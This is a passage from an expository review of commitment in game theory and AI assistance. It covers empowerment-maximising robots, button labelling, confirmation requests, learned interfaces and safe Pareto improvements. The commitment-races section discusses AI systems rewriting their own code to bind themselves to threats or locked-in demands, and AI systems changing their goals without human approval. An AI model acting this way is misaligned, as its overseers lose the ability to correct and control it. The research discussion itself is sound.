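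Both versions make assumptions about what people want, because someone has to write the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that the results can be distorted if the list divides some goals more finely than others. If it contained ten versions of catching a train and only one of taking a nap, the robot would give too much weight to catching trains.

### A better guarantee with a worse result

The proof shows that a smaller set of actions can't lower the human's cautious estimate, but it doesn't show that the human will do better. Suppose the robot has three actions left, which would give the human a chance of 1, 0.6 or 0 of reaching their goal. The cautious estimate is the lowest of these, 0. If the robot commits to the second action, the estimate rises to 0.6. But if the robot would otherwise have taken the first action, the human's actual chance of reaching their goal falls from 1 to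 0.6.

The easy solution in this case is for the robot to rule out only the third action, which also raises the cautious estimate to 0.6 but leaves the best action available. With several possible goals, there may be no action that is safe to remove. In the office example, locking the door is the worst action for someone with a train to catch but the best for someone with a report to finish. Promising not to lock it guarantees the traveller at least 0.8 but lowers the writer's best possible chance from 0.9 to 0.8.

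Heitzig and Potham's robot has a reason to avoid bad commitments of this kind because its reward depends on effective goal attainment. They prove that under certain conditions the robot does best by committing to the plan it would have followed anyway. The illustration is a problem for the view that the robot should maximise the cautious estimate, or that it should always rule out as much as possible.

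### When a better bad option does harm

The other limit comes from human error. In a second constructed example, a human has two actions worth 1 and 0, and β is 5. The human chooses the better action about 99.3% of the time, so the average result is 0.993. If the robot makes a commitment that raises the value of the worse action to 0.1, the human chooses that action 1.1% of the time instead of 0.7%. The average result falls to 0.990, because the more frequent mistakes outweigh the smaller loss from each one.

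A β of 5 is within the range that Heitzig and Potham suggest, about 3 to 7. They base this range on the assumption that people typically make mistakes between 0.1% and 5% of the time.

Larger improvements to the worse action can do more harm. The average keeps falling until the worse action is worth about 0.74, when it reaches 0.944. It doesn't get back to 0.993 until the worse action is worth almost 0.99. The effect also grows with the number of worse actions. With nine instead of one, raising them all from 0 to 0.1 lowers the average from 0.943 to 0.918.

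This matters for the proof when there are several steps. The equation for Q includes V, the value of continuing from the next state, which depends on the choices the human will probably make there. If the robot restricts itself at the second step, V can fall, for example from 0.993 to 0.990, even if every action the human has at that step looks at least as good as before. The lower V makes the first step look worse. The proof therefore covers only a single step, with the values of later states held fixed.

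Effective goal attainment can fall too. Suppose the robot was always going to act in a way that made the human's worse action worth 0.1, but the human feared it was worth 0. Before the commitment, this fear made the human less likely to choose that action, and their real average was 0.994. Once the robot promises to do what it had already planned, the human chooses the worse action more often, and the average drops to 0.990.

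Heitzig and Potham note that unless β is small enough, their calculation of human values is not monotonic, so raising one value can lower another that depends on it. In the example with two actions, β would have to be below about 1.28 to rule this out. A human with a β that low would choose the worse action more than a fifth of the time.

Computer scientists have known for decades that this way of averaging can cause problems. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) describes a simple problem with two states in which a learning algorithm that uses this average never settles on stable values. It proposes another formula, mellowmax, whose result never falls when one of the values rises. With its parameter set to 5, mellowmax gives 0.863 for values of 1 and 0, and 0.864 for values of 1 and 0.1. Using mellowmax in the robot's model would remove this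 problem, but the model would then describe a human who makes far more mistakes, with an average of 0.863 instead of 0.993 for values of 1 and 0.

The problem also disappears if the human always chooses the best action. The value of each state is then the highest value among the human's actions, which can't fall when the value of one action rises. Working backwards from the last step extends the proof to any finite number of steps, as long as the robot's commitments don't change the human's habits or what counts as reaching a goal.

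## Labelled buttons and promised responses to commands

A robot that doesn't know what someone wants can still promise what it will do if they ask. Heitzig and Potham work through a very simple game with one human, two tasks and two buttons. The human wants the robot to do either task A or task B, but the robot doesn't know which. The game ends once the robot has done one of them.

### The two-button game

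The robot moves first. It can:

- do task A without waiting for the human
- do task B without waiting for the human
- commit to doing A if the human presses button 1 and B if they press button 2
- commit to the reverse
- make no commitment and wait for the human to press a button.

In the last case, the robot may still have a secret plan for how to respond to each button. (The human can also press neither button, but the numbers below ignore this option.)

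The robot prefers whatever gives the human the most power. With a reliability exponent ζ of 2, power is log₂ X, where X is the sum of the squared chances of reaching each goal.

If the robot simply does A, a human who wants A succeeds for certain and a human who wants B fails. X is then 1² + 0² = 1, which is 0 bits. Doing B gives the same result.

If the robot waits without labelling the buttons, it could do the wrong task after either one, so both have a worst-case value of 0. The human therefore presses one at random. If the robot's secret plan is to do A after one button and B after the other, each goal is achieved with probability 1/2, so X = (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5, or −1 bit. The human would have more power if the robot ignored the buttons and did A.

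If the robot commits to a labelling, the right button is worth 1 to the human and the wrong one 0. The human presses the right button with probability p = e^β/(e^β + 1), so X = 2p².

| β | Chance of pressing the right button | X | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.77 | −0.37 |
| 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.55 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.97 | 0.98 |
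| Infinite | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Labelling the buttons is better than acting unasked only if p is above about 0.707, which requires β to be above about 0.88. This requirement is easy to meet, since a person with a β of 0.88 would press the wrong button 29% of the time.

Even so, the robot's choice below this threshold is questionable. Suppose the human presses the right button 70% of the time and is equally likely to want A or B. With labels, they get what they want 70% of the time. If the robot does A unasked, they get what they want only half the time. The robot still prefers to do A, because X is 1 for acting and 0.98 for labelling. This happens because the reliability exponent gives one certain outcome more weight than two likely ones. With an exponent of 3, p would have to be above 0.79 for the robot to prefer labelling, and with an exponent just above 1, it would only have to be slightly above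 one half.

The case for labels holds even if the human doesn't assume the worst. Heitzig and Potham point out that if the human thought A and B were equally likely after either button, both buttons would have a value of 1/2 instead of 0. The human would still have no reason to prefer either button and would press one at random.

### How a button gets its meaning

Both labellings give the same X, because nothing else in the game distinguishes the buttons. Before the robot commits, it can do either task after either button. Committing to the first labelling rules out doing B after button 1 and A after button 2. From then on, pressing button 1 is a way of asking for A, but only because of what the robot has ruled out.

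A spoken command can get its meaning in the same way. If a robot promises to make tea whenever someone says "tea", the word becomes a way to get tea. In the model, "blue" would work just as well. Heitzig and Potham expect that making such promises will turn their robot into an assistant that follows instructions. A promise can link a short command to a long and complex task, and the robot doesn't have to guess which command anyone will give.

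These promises are conditional commitments, like the threats that Harrenstein and colleagues study. A leader making a threat has to know which response the follower would dislike, while a robot labelling its buttons only needs a list of tasks that people might want. People also have to believe the labels, and the model assumes that they do.

Habits can make one labelling better than the other, which is why a robot in an English-speaking house should respond to "tea" by making tea. In an invented example, a human has a β of 2 but 20% of the time acts from a habit of pressing button 1 for A and button 2 for B. If the labels match the habit, the human presses the right button 90% of the time, and X is 1.64. If the labels are reversed, this falls to 70%, and X is 0.99, slightly worse than if the robot had acted unasked.

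Knowing something about the human's goals can also change the answer. Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest that a robot could give each goal a weight that reflects how likely it is, and update the weights as it learns. If the human wants A with probability 0.9, doing A unasked scores 0.9 × 1² = 0.9. Labelling scores p², which is only 0.78 when β is 2, so the robot should just do A unless β is above about 2.9. Labels are most useful when the robot knows little about what the human wants and the human is good at using them.

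### Committing to a complete plan

Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot that can commit at the start to a complete plan, which specifies what it will do in every later situation. Their Proposition 1 states that the robot does best to commit to its best plan straight away. It has four main conditions:

- There is only one human.
- Both the human and the robot always choose the action that looks best to them, apart from any habits the human has.
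- The robot can commit to any plan that doesn't involve choosing at random.
- The commitment has no side effects. It doesn't change the human's habits or what counts as reaching a goal.

The proof compares two situations. In one, the robot makes no commitment and follows the plan that is best for it in that case. In the other, it commits to the same plan. The robot behaves identically in both, so any given course of action by the human has the same chance of success. But once the robot has committed, it has only one action left at each point, so the human's cautious estimates are accurate and they choose the best course for their goal. Without the commitment, they may choose a worse one. For every goal, then, the human's chance of success is at least as high with the commitment.

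The conditions matter because accurate information could make a bad action look more tempting to a human who sometimes made mistakes, as in the examples with β = 5 above. If there were several humans, one person's better-informed choice could hinder another.

This argument shows that it is better to announce a plan than to keep it secret. Heitzig and Potham also conclude that no other commitment would be better, but this doesn't follow, and their own two-button game is a counterexample. If the robot makes no commitment, even a perfectly rational human has to press a button at random, so the robot's best plan is to do A whatever happens. Committing to that plan gives X = 1, whereas committing to a labelling gives X = 2.

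The error is to hold the robot's plan fixed at whatever was best when the human was guessing. The best plan to announce may be one that would be useless if kept secret. To find it, the robot has to predict how the human would respond to each possible commitment, as a Stackelberg leader does. It can make a separate prediction for each goal on its list, so it still doesn't need to know which goal the human has. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version of the result uses different assumptions about the human's beliefs, but its proof has the same gap.

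The comparison also covers only the human's power at a given point. If the robot cares about their power later, it may have a reason to leave them unsure of what it will do. Someone who knows that the robot will help them buy a boat may spend all their savings on it, and end up with fewer options than if they had been unsure and kept the money.

### A few buttons for many goals

A complete plan can be too complicated to explain. Heitzig and Potham therefore consider a robot with a limited number of buttons, k. The robot labels each button with one plan, the human presses one, and the robot must then follow that plan. A perfectly rational human presses whichever button gives their goal the best chance. The robot should therefore choose plans that give as many goals as possible at least one good button.

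In this invented example, a household robot has two buttons and the human has one of four possible goals.

| Robot's plan | Tea | Coffee | Tidy kitchen | Tidy lounge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make coffee | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bring a tray for making either drink | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tidy both rooms quickly | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the buttons are for making tea and tidying the kitchen, X is 2, or 1 bit. If they are for the tray and for tidying both rooms, X is 2 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.8² = 2.9, or about 1.5 bits. Broad labels are better here because the broad plans are fairly reliable. If the tray gave each drink-lover a 60% chance, it would add 0.72 to X, less than the 1 that making tea adds.

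With thousands of goals and plans, the robot couldn't check every combination. Heitzig and Potham suggest an approximate method based on k-means clustering, a standard technique for sorting data into groups:

1. Pick k goals at random and assign one to each button.
2. For each button, find the plan that gives the most power over the goals assigned to it.
3. Reassign every goal to the button that now gives it the best chance.
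4. Repeat the second and third steps until the groups stop changing.

The method can get stuck. Suppose it starts with tea on button 1 and coffee on button 2, and assigns a goal to button 1 whenever both buttons are equally good for it. The two tidying goals have no chance of being achieved with either button, so the method assigns them to button 1 with tea. The best plan for that group is to tidy both rooms. Tea then has no chance with either button, so it stays on button 1 and the groups stop changing. The human ends up with one button for tidying and one for coffee, and X is 2.28 instead of 2.9. Running the method from several starting points would reduce this risk.

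### How many options to offer

A robot that can add as many buttons as it likes faces a different problem, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. Suppose each of k buttons leads for certain to a different goal. The human picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), so

X = k × (e^β/(e^β + k − 1))^ζ

Adding a button adds a goal but makes the human less likely to reach each of the others. Heitzig and Potham show that X is highest when

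k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2 and β = 2, this gives 6.4, so the robot would offer six options. With β = 5 it would offer 147. Heitzig and Potham consider values of β from 3 to 7 typical, and across that range the best number rises from 19 to about 1,100. A robot that maximised empowerment, the older measure that ignores goals and human error, would instead offer as many options as it could.

Surprisingly, when ζ is 2, a human with the recommended number of options chooses the right one only about half the time. With β = 5 and 147 options, they succeed 50.4% of the time and have 5.2 bits of power. With ten options, they would succeed 94% of the time but have only 3.2 bits. Most people would probably prefer a remote control with ten buttons to one with 147 if these were their success rates. Raising ζ makes the robot more careful. With ζ = 11, it would offer about 15 options, and the human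 would choose correctly about 91% of the time.

The formula also treats every wrong option as equally tempting. A designer can make a long menu easier to use by sorting it or grouping similar items, but the model can't represent this.

### Asking for confirmation

A robot can also promise to act only after the human has confirmed a command. In another of Heitzig and Potham's games, the robot chooses a number k and commits to doing A or B once the human has given the same command k times in a row, which means asking for confirmation k − 1 times. If the human contradicts themselves, the process starts again.

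The human gives the wrong answer with probability ε at each step, so they get the wrong task only if they make the same mistake k times in a row. But each step takes time, and the human values later success less, by a discount factor γ per step. If the robot cares only about the human's current power, it should choose the k that maximises

(1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k q)

where q is the probability that the human contradicts themselves in a given round. In the 2026 version of the game, Heitzig and Potham also discount the time that the successful round takes, which multiplies this value by γ^k. The results for an error rate of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99 are:

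| Times the human must give the command | Chance of eventually getting the wrong task | Value in 2025 version | Value in 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.984 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.988 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.980 | 0.941 |

The robot asks for confirmation twice in the 2025 version and once in the 2026 version. In both, asking once and asking twice differ little in value, and the first request brings most of the benefit.

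More patient humans get more requests. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the robot in the 2026 version would ask three times. A higher error rate can increase or decrease the number of requests. With a discount factor of 0.99 in that version, the robot asks once if the error rate is 10%, twice at 30%, but only once at 48%, because a human who makes that many mistakes often fails to confirm a correct command.

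Heitzig and Potham give a second reason for the robot to ask, which applies when the task can't be undone. The human can still choose either task until the robot acts, so a robot that cares about the human's later power will ask more often. It will still obey eventually, because a human whose commands never had any effect couldn't reach either goal.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent slips, like pressing the wrong key. Someone who has misunderstood what task A involves will confirm the same wrong command every time, so a clearer label would help them more than another request.

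### What the grid-world experiment tested

The locked-door experiment, in which the robot learned to fetch a key and let the simulated human through, is the only test of Heitzig and Potham's approach in the 2025 paper. Training had two phases. In the first, the simulated human learned to reach each open square on the grid, while the robot increasingly chose whatever action was worst for the human's goal. This gave the robot its model of a cautious human. In the second, the robot learned to increase that human's power, with every open square counting as a possible goal.

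The human's power increased most through actions that gave them access to new parts of the grid, so the robot went for the key and the door in all five runs.

The experiment did not test commitments. The robot had no way to make a promise, and the human didn't need one, because they could walk through the door once it was open. A test of commitments would require the human to act first, such as by walking to one of two doors before the robot unlocked either. The theory predicts that the robot would then announce which door it was going to unlock. Heitzig and Potham dropped the grid world from the 2026 paper and left empirical tests to a companion paper.

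### Interfaces that learn what commands mean

There is more experimental evidence on a related problem, in which a machine must work out how to respond to a person's commands without knowing what they want. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) train interfaces that begin with a random response to each command. The interface never learns what the user's task is, and nobody tells it whether it has responded correctly.

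The method assumes that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive. The interface earns a reward equal to the mutual information between the user's command and the resulting change in the environment. This measures how much someone could work out about the command from seeing only the change. The reward is high when users give varied commands overall but predictable ones in any given situation, and when the commands affect what happens.

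The assumption about erratic commands is meant to handle scrambled controls. If someone randomly swapped the letters on a keyboard, each key would still produce one letter, so the user would have just as much influence over what appeared on the screen. But Reddy and colleagues expect the user to hesitate and press wrong keys, which lowers the reward.

They first checked the reward against 540,000 time steps of data from earlier studies, in which people typed by moving their eyes, controlled a simulated robot arm or played the video game Lunar Lander. In four of the five datasets, interfaces with higher mutual information tended to help users do better at their tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

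In one Lunar Lander dataset, the correlation was negative at first. An automatic assistant was overriding many of the player's commands to prevent crashes, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased their influence over where the craft landed. When Reddy and colleagues measured influence over the end of the game instead, the correlation became positive. Choosing the right time span therefore requires some knowledge of what the user is trying to control.

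They then trained an interface with 12 people, who used a mouse to move a cursor to a target. The interface rotated each mouse movement by some angle, and kept each angle for ten attempts before trying another. In less than 30 minutes, it learned angles that worked much better than random ones. People rated their agreement that the system improved over time at 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.3 for random angles. They also reported feeling slightly more in control, but this difference was not statistically significant.

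The interface usually settled on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees, which reverses every movement. This is similar to the two-button game, where either labelling works. Other angles were much harder to use, and participants, including one who could tell what the angle was, said that those near 90 degrees were the most difficult. So some mappings are harder to use than others even when people know how the machine will respond. Heitzig and Potham's model can represent this if β is higher for some labellings, which gives the robot a reason to choose those.

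Reddy and colleagues also tested a harder task with one expert user, the first author, who played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. There was no obvious way to match gestures to engines. After 200 games, the interface had learned a mapping with which he usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed.

Their interface finds a good mapping but doesn't show users what it is. Several participants described spending their first few attempts with each new angle working out the mapping. A robot that could label its controls would save them this effort, and committing to keep those labels would save them from repeating it. But a robot that commits too early can't correct a mapping that turns out to be awkward.

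Later work has tried to make learned mappings easier to understand. *LIMIT* (2023) studies signals from the machine to the person, such as coloured lights that tell someone where to look for a lost phone. A person may at first read the lights backwards and go left when the phone is on the right. This still counts as success under the interface's objective, because the person is responding consistently to the signal. The method relies on the person to notice the mistake and adapt, while the interface gives more weight to their recent behaviour. *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors* (2024) adds assumptions about which mappings people are likely to expect, since mutual information alone does not account for those expectations.

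Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved in 2026 how serious this weakness can be. In their example, a human has two possible goals, and a working interface lets them reach whichever one they want 90% of the time. A second interface swaps the results, so a human who pursues one goal can only reach the other. With either interface, an observer who sees the outcome learns 0.9 bits about the human's goal, so a robot that maximised this information would rate the two interfaces equally.

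The proof assumes that the human doesn't adapt. In the cursor study, people did adapt to reversed controls, so a swapped interface may do little lasting harm when users get many attempts, but it matters much more when they get only one. If a robot has promised to do A after button 1 and does B instead, a human who wanted A has no second chance to press the other button. The problem would show up in Heitzig and Potham's measure, which counts how often people reach the goals they are pursuing.

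## The case for keeping options open

An agent that gives up an option may later learn something that makes it want the option back. A leader who has to choose from a badly designed list of commitments can also end up worse off than with no commitment at all. Agents who gain by committing first may commit before they have thought enough.

### The cost of committing too early

In this invented example, a concert organiser can use a park or a hall tomorrow. The park would earn her as much as the hall if it stays dry, but $600 less if it rains. A food van at the park would add $200 to her takings, but its owner must decide today whether to come, and will do so only if the concert is at least 90% likely to be there.

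If the organiser commits to the park, the van comes, but she can no longer move to the hall if it rains. Whether committing is worth it depends on the chance of rain.

| Chance of rain | Does the van come without a commitment? | Average effect of committing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | −$20 |
| 20% | No | +$80 |
| 33% | No | About $0 |
| 50% | No | −$100 |

If the chance of rain is 5%, the van would come anyway, so the commitment only forces the organiser to stay in the park if it rains. Above 10%, the commitment brings in $200 that she would otherwise miss, but costs her $600 times the chance of rain. She should therefore commit only if the chance of rain is between 10% and 33%.

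The expected loss from giving up an option is the chance that it turns out to be the best, multiplied by how much better it would then be than the best remaining option. A commitment is worth making only if the change in the follower's behaviour is worth more than this loss.

A looser commitment can do better than either a full commitment or none. Suppose there is a 32% chance of drizzle, which would cost a park concert $250, and an 8% chance of a storm, which would cost it $2,000. If the organiser commits to the park in all weathers, she loses $40 on average. If she promises to stay there unless there is a storm, there is a 92% chance that the concert will be in the park. That is enough for the van's owner, and the organiser gains $104 on average.

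The organiser can only write exceptions for events she thinks of in advance. This problem doesn't arise in Heitzig and Potham's argument that a robot should announce its best complete plan, because they assume the plan covers everything that could happen.

### When a choice of commitments hurts the leader

In the models of Renou and of Bade and colleagues, players choose freely which actions to rule out. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study a leader who must choose from a fixed list of sets of actions, which they call a commitment structure. Every action is in at least one set. The leader publicly picks a set, then both players act at the same time, with the leader restricted to that set.

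If the only set the leader can commit to contains all the leader's actions, the leader can't rule anything out and gets the Cournot payoff. If each action is a set of its own, the leader can commit to any single action and gets the Stackelberg payoff. Most commitment structures lie between these extremes, but the leader's payoff can still fall outside the range between the Cournot and Stackelberg payoffs.

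Bizzotto and colleagues show this with two identical firms. The leader produces x, the follower produces y, and each can produce up to 5/3. The leader's profit is x − xy − 0.6x², and the follower's is y − xy − 0.6y². A firm's best reply to the other firm's quantity q is (1 − q)/1.2, or zero if q is above 1.

Suppose the leader must choose between two sets:

- **Small output:** more than 1/8, up to 1/3
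- **Everything else:** from 0 to 1/8, or more than 1/3.

| What the leader can do | Leader produces | Follower produces | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to any quantity | 1 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Make no commitment | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.124 |
| Choose between the two sets (worse equilibrium) | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.081 |

The leader might settle for 0.081 because of what happens after each choice. If it picks small output, it produces 1/3, the most it can, and earns 0.081.

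If the leader picks everything else, there are two equilibria. In one, both firms produce the Cournot quantity, 5/11, and the leader earns 0.124. In the other, the follower expects the leader to produce only 1/8, so it produces 0.729. The leader's best reply would be 0.226, but that falls in the gap between the permitted quantities. Producing 1/8 earns the leader 0.0245, while any quantity above 1/3 earns it less than 0.0236, so it produces 1/8, as the follower expected. A leader who foresees this second equilibrium picks small output instead.

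This can't happen if the list divides the leader's quantities into intervals that don't overlap. One of the intervals must contain 5/11. Suppose the leader picks that interval and the follower expects some lower quantity. The leader would then want to produce more, and it can, because the interval has no gap between that quantity and 5/11. The same reasoning rules out any higher quantity, since the leader would then want to produce less. Only 5/11 is left, so the leader can always secure 0.124. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that with any such division into intervals, the leader gets at least its lowest Cournot payoff.

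Overlapping intervals can cause a loss if the game has several Cournot outcomes. In another of their examples, two firms choose locations between 0 and 1 and benefit from being close together. Without commitments, they can settle at 0, 1/2 or 1, and the leader gets 0.5 in each case. Suppose the leader must commit to either the interval from 0 to 3/4 or the interval from 1/4 to 1. If it picks the first, the follower may expect it to go to 3/4 and therefore go to 1. The leader can then get no closer than 3/4, and its payoff falls to 0.344. If it picks the second, it can end up at 1/4 in the same way.

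A leader who is free not to commit has less reason to worry about these losses. If the list also includes the full action set, the leader is again sure of its lowest Cournot payoff. The losses also depend on the follower expecting the worse equilibrium. In the example with two quantity sets, the follower could reason that a leader who turned down a certain 0.081 must be planning to produce 5/11. Bizzotto and colleagues show that this kind of reasoning rules out some but not all of the bad equilibria.

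The result matters most to people who design commitments for others, such as regulators. A ceiling on output keeps the permitted quantities in a single interval, but a ban on medium quantities splits them into two.

### Racing to commit first

In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, so each driver has a reason to do it before the other. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this pressure could lead agents to commit before they have thought enough, with disastrous results.

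An agent that chooses purely by expected consequences gives in to a credible threat, even if the other side created the threat only to exploit the agent. It also makes threats whenever it expects others to give in. Among such agents, whoever commits first can therefore control much of what the others do.

An agent can commit "first" without committing earlier in time, if another agent learns of its commitment before making its own. The agent that learns of the commitment has to adapt to it, so learning about other agents can be a disadvantage. Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early, when it knows little.

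*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI systems that want the same resource. Each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it, but the other needs time to verify this. Both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two parties split a resource equally if neither locks in a demand. If only one does, it gets 60% and the other accepts 40%. If both do, they fight and get nothing. Locking in a demand is then the better choice for a party that thinks the other is less than 20% likely to have done the same. If both think so, both lock in demands and get nothing. If each party instead lost the equivalent of the whole resource in a fight, the threshold would fall to just under 7%. A worse conflict therefore makes the parties more careful but doesn't remove the incentive to lock in a demand.

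Even agents that only want to be fair could clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that have modified themselves to punish anyone who asks for too much, but use different formulas for a fair share. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get.

Suppose that A and B could each get up to 10, and that B can have all 10 as long as A takes no more than 5. Each unit A gets beyond 5 reduces B's amount by two. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If each party insists on the solution that favours it, A demands 6.7 and B demands 10, and they can't both get what they demand.

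One objection is that advanced systems would see the danger and choose wiser commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would face pressure to commit early, before they have had time to become wise. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that AI systems could bind themselves simply by changing their code, that others would find these commitments easier to believe, and that concern for reputation might restrain AI systems less than it restrains people.

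A third objection is that any system that accepted this argument would also accept other bad arguments for haste, and so couldn't do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it. These replies make a race plausible but don't show that it is likely, and Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big.

### Making a clash less costly

The remedy of having each party demand 60% unless the other has already locked in an incompatible demand may not work, as the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group that published DiGiovanni's agenda, points out. If others know that a party will back down, they have a reason to make high demands of it, so it may prefer a demand with no exceptions.

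*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants arranging a meeting for two people fail to agree on a time, even though they can read each other's programs. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second person, and the second slot is worth 1 and 3. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth 0. Each assistant may believe that the other will probably use a program that insists on its own favourite slot but yields to a program that never gives way. Both then use programs that never give way, and the meeting doesn't happen.

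The assistants could avoid this by adding a clause to their programs. If their choices clash and both programs contain the clause, they take the third slot. Each person then gets 1 instead of 0, and the clause changes nothing when the choices agree.

This is a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, and it is safe if the parties can be sure of this without predicting how they would otherwise have played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines the idea for players who appoint representatives to play for them. Π(G) is the outcome the representatives would reach in game G, and a new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if every player is certain to like Π(G′) at least as much as Π(G).

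In the main example, two countries dispute a desert that contains oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army.

| | Armed, demand | Armed, refrain | Unarmed, demand | Unarmed, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Armed, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Armed, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Unarmed, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
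| **Unarmed, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm. If both also demand the desert, they go to war. Their parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions and don't know what the commissions will choose.

The parliaments can improve on this with a joint agreement. Each tells its commission to choose only between the two unarmed actions, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same numbers as when both countries were armed, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that they will make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. All the other results stay the same.

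In the equilibrium where both commissions behave alike, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war would break out one time in 16. The agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1, but the parliaments don't need to know these probabilities to see that it can't hurt them.

### What safe Pareto improvements leave unsolved

A safety requirement excludes some attractive deals. Suppose that by default one party will get 4 and the other 0, with equal chances of winning. A deal that gave both parties 3 would beat their average of 2, but it isn't safe, because the party who would have won gets 3 instead of 4. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that some games have improvements like this that no safe agreement can match.

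Many games have no safe improvement. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 50,000 random two-player games at each size from three to nine actions per player. Agreements of the kind in the desert example existed in only 6.4% of these games.

In another method, the players agree which real actions and payments each combination of meaningless tokens will trigger, then choose their tokens. This did much better, producing a safe improvement in 46.3% of the games, although in most of these only one player could gain. Games with random payoffs may not resemble real disputes, so these percentages are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often rivals could use these methods.

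Chicken is a difficult case because it has no spare actions like the unarmed ones. In one version, each driver's payoff is −9 if they crash, and the two drivers' payoffs add up to 6 in every other outcome. Even payments between the drivers don't allow a safe improvement, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a bet with an outsider can.

The drivers choose tokens and sell the outsider a contract that pays 24 if both choose "dare". If both do, they avoid the real crash, collect their combined 6 and pay the outsider 24. They split the loss of 18 equally, so each is left with −9, as in a crash. Their incentives are unchanged, but they keep the price of the contract. An outsider who expects each driver to dare one time in six would pay up to 2/3 for it.

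Where several safe improvements exist, the parties have to agree on one. Oesterheld and Conitzer add an option to the desert dispute that lets one country annex the desert peacefully if both countries choose it. Each country then prefers a different agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party could accept whichever safe improvement the other proposes, since even the less favourable one removes the risk of war. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, allowing payments made safe improvements more common but harder to agree on.

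Each party must also want to renegotiate, but making a clash less harmful may lead the other side to demand more. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each will prefer to renegotiate and will get at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. In the meeting example, this guarantees each person a payoff of at least 1.

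In his later agenda, DiGiovanni is more cautious about this result. The result assumes that the parties commit independently, that they don't expect others to punish them for offering to renegotiate, and that they can verify how the other side would have responded to different commitments. He also says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers an unconditional fallback, which makes it exploitable.

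Finally, a hasty commitment can rule out a safe improvement before anyone has considered it. One proposal is to give an AI system an extra goal for others to threaten in place of what it really values, so that a threat does less damage if someone carries it out. If developers had banned their system from changing its goals without human approval, it could not adopt the extra goal when no human was available to approve it. DiGiovanni therefore wants AI companies to keep such options open where they can do so easily. Even supporters of this kind of commitment have a reason not to make other commitments too soon.

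### Giving up only harmful options

The commitments that cause races are mostly refusals to concede. A driver who throws away her steering wheel can no longer swerve, and a party that locks in a demand for 60% can no longer accept less. Two such commitments can be incompatible.

Commitments to give up harmful options, by contrast, give the parties no reason to race. If each party ruled out demanding more than 50% of the resource, their demands would be compatible even if they committed at the same moment without knowing about each other. Neither would gain by going first. They might even prefer to wait, since a party that limits itself to 50% could still face a demand for 60% from the other.

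The two firms show the same difference. The follower earns less with every unit the leader produces, until the follower stops producing, so the leader's large quantities are the ones that harm it. If the leader accepts a ceiling of 1/2, it can still produce 5/11 and earn 0.124. The ceiling doesn't change the leader's profit, because the follower already expected it to produce 5/11. To earn 0.400, the leader has to give up all quantities below 1, which the follower prefers.

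Giving up a harmful option can still weaken a party's bargaining position. In the desert dispute, a country that disarms alone gets −5. If both disarm and nothing else changes, demanding the desert becomes the better choice for each, and both get 1. A country that would have won the desert and received 2 is worse off, because the risk of war no longer discourages its rival from demanding it too. The parliaments therefore also have to change how their commissions value a clash.

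In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study agreements that rule out actions without changing anyone's goals. They prove that deciding whether a game has a safe agreement of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method does this efficiently for every game.

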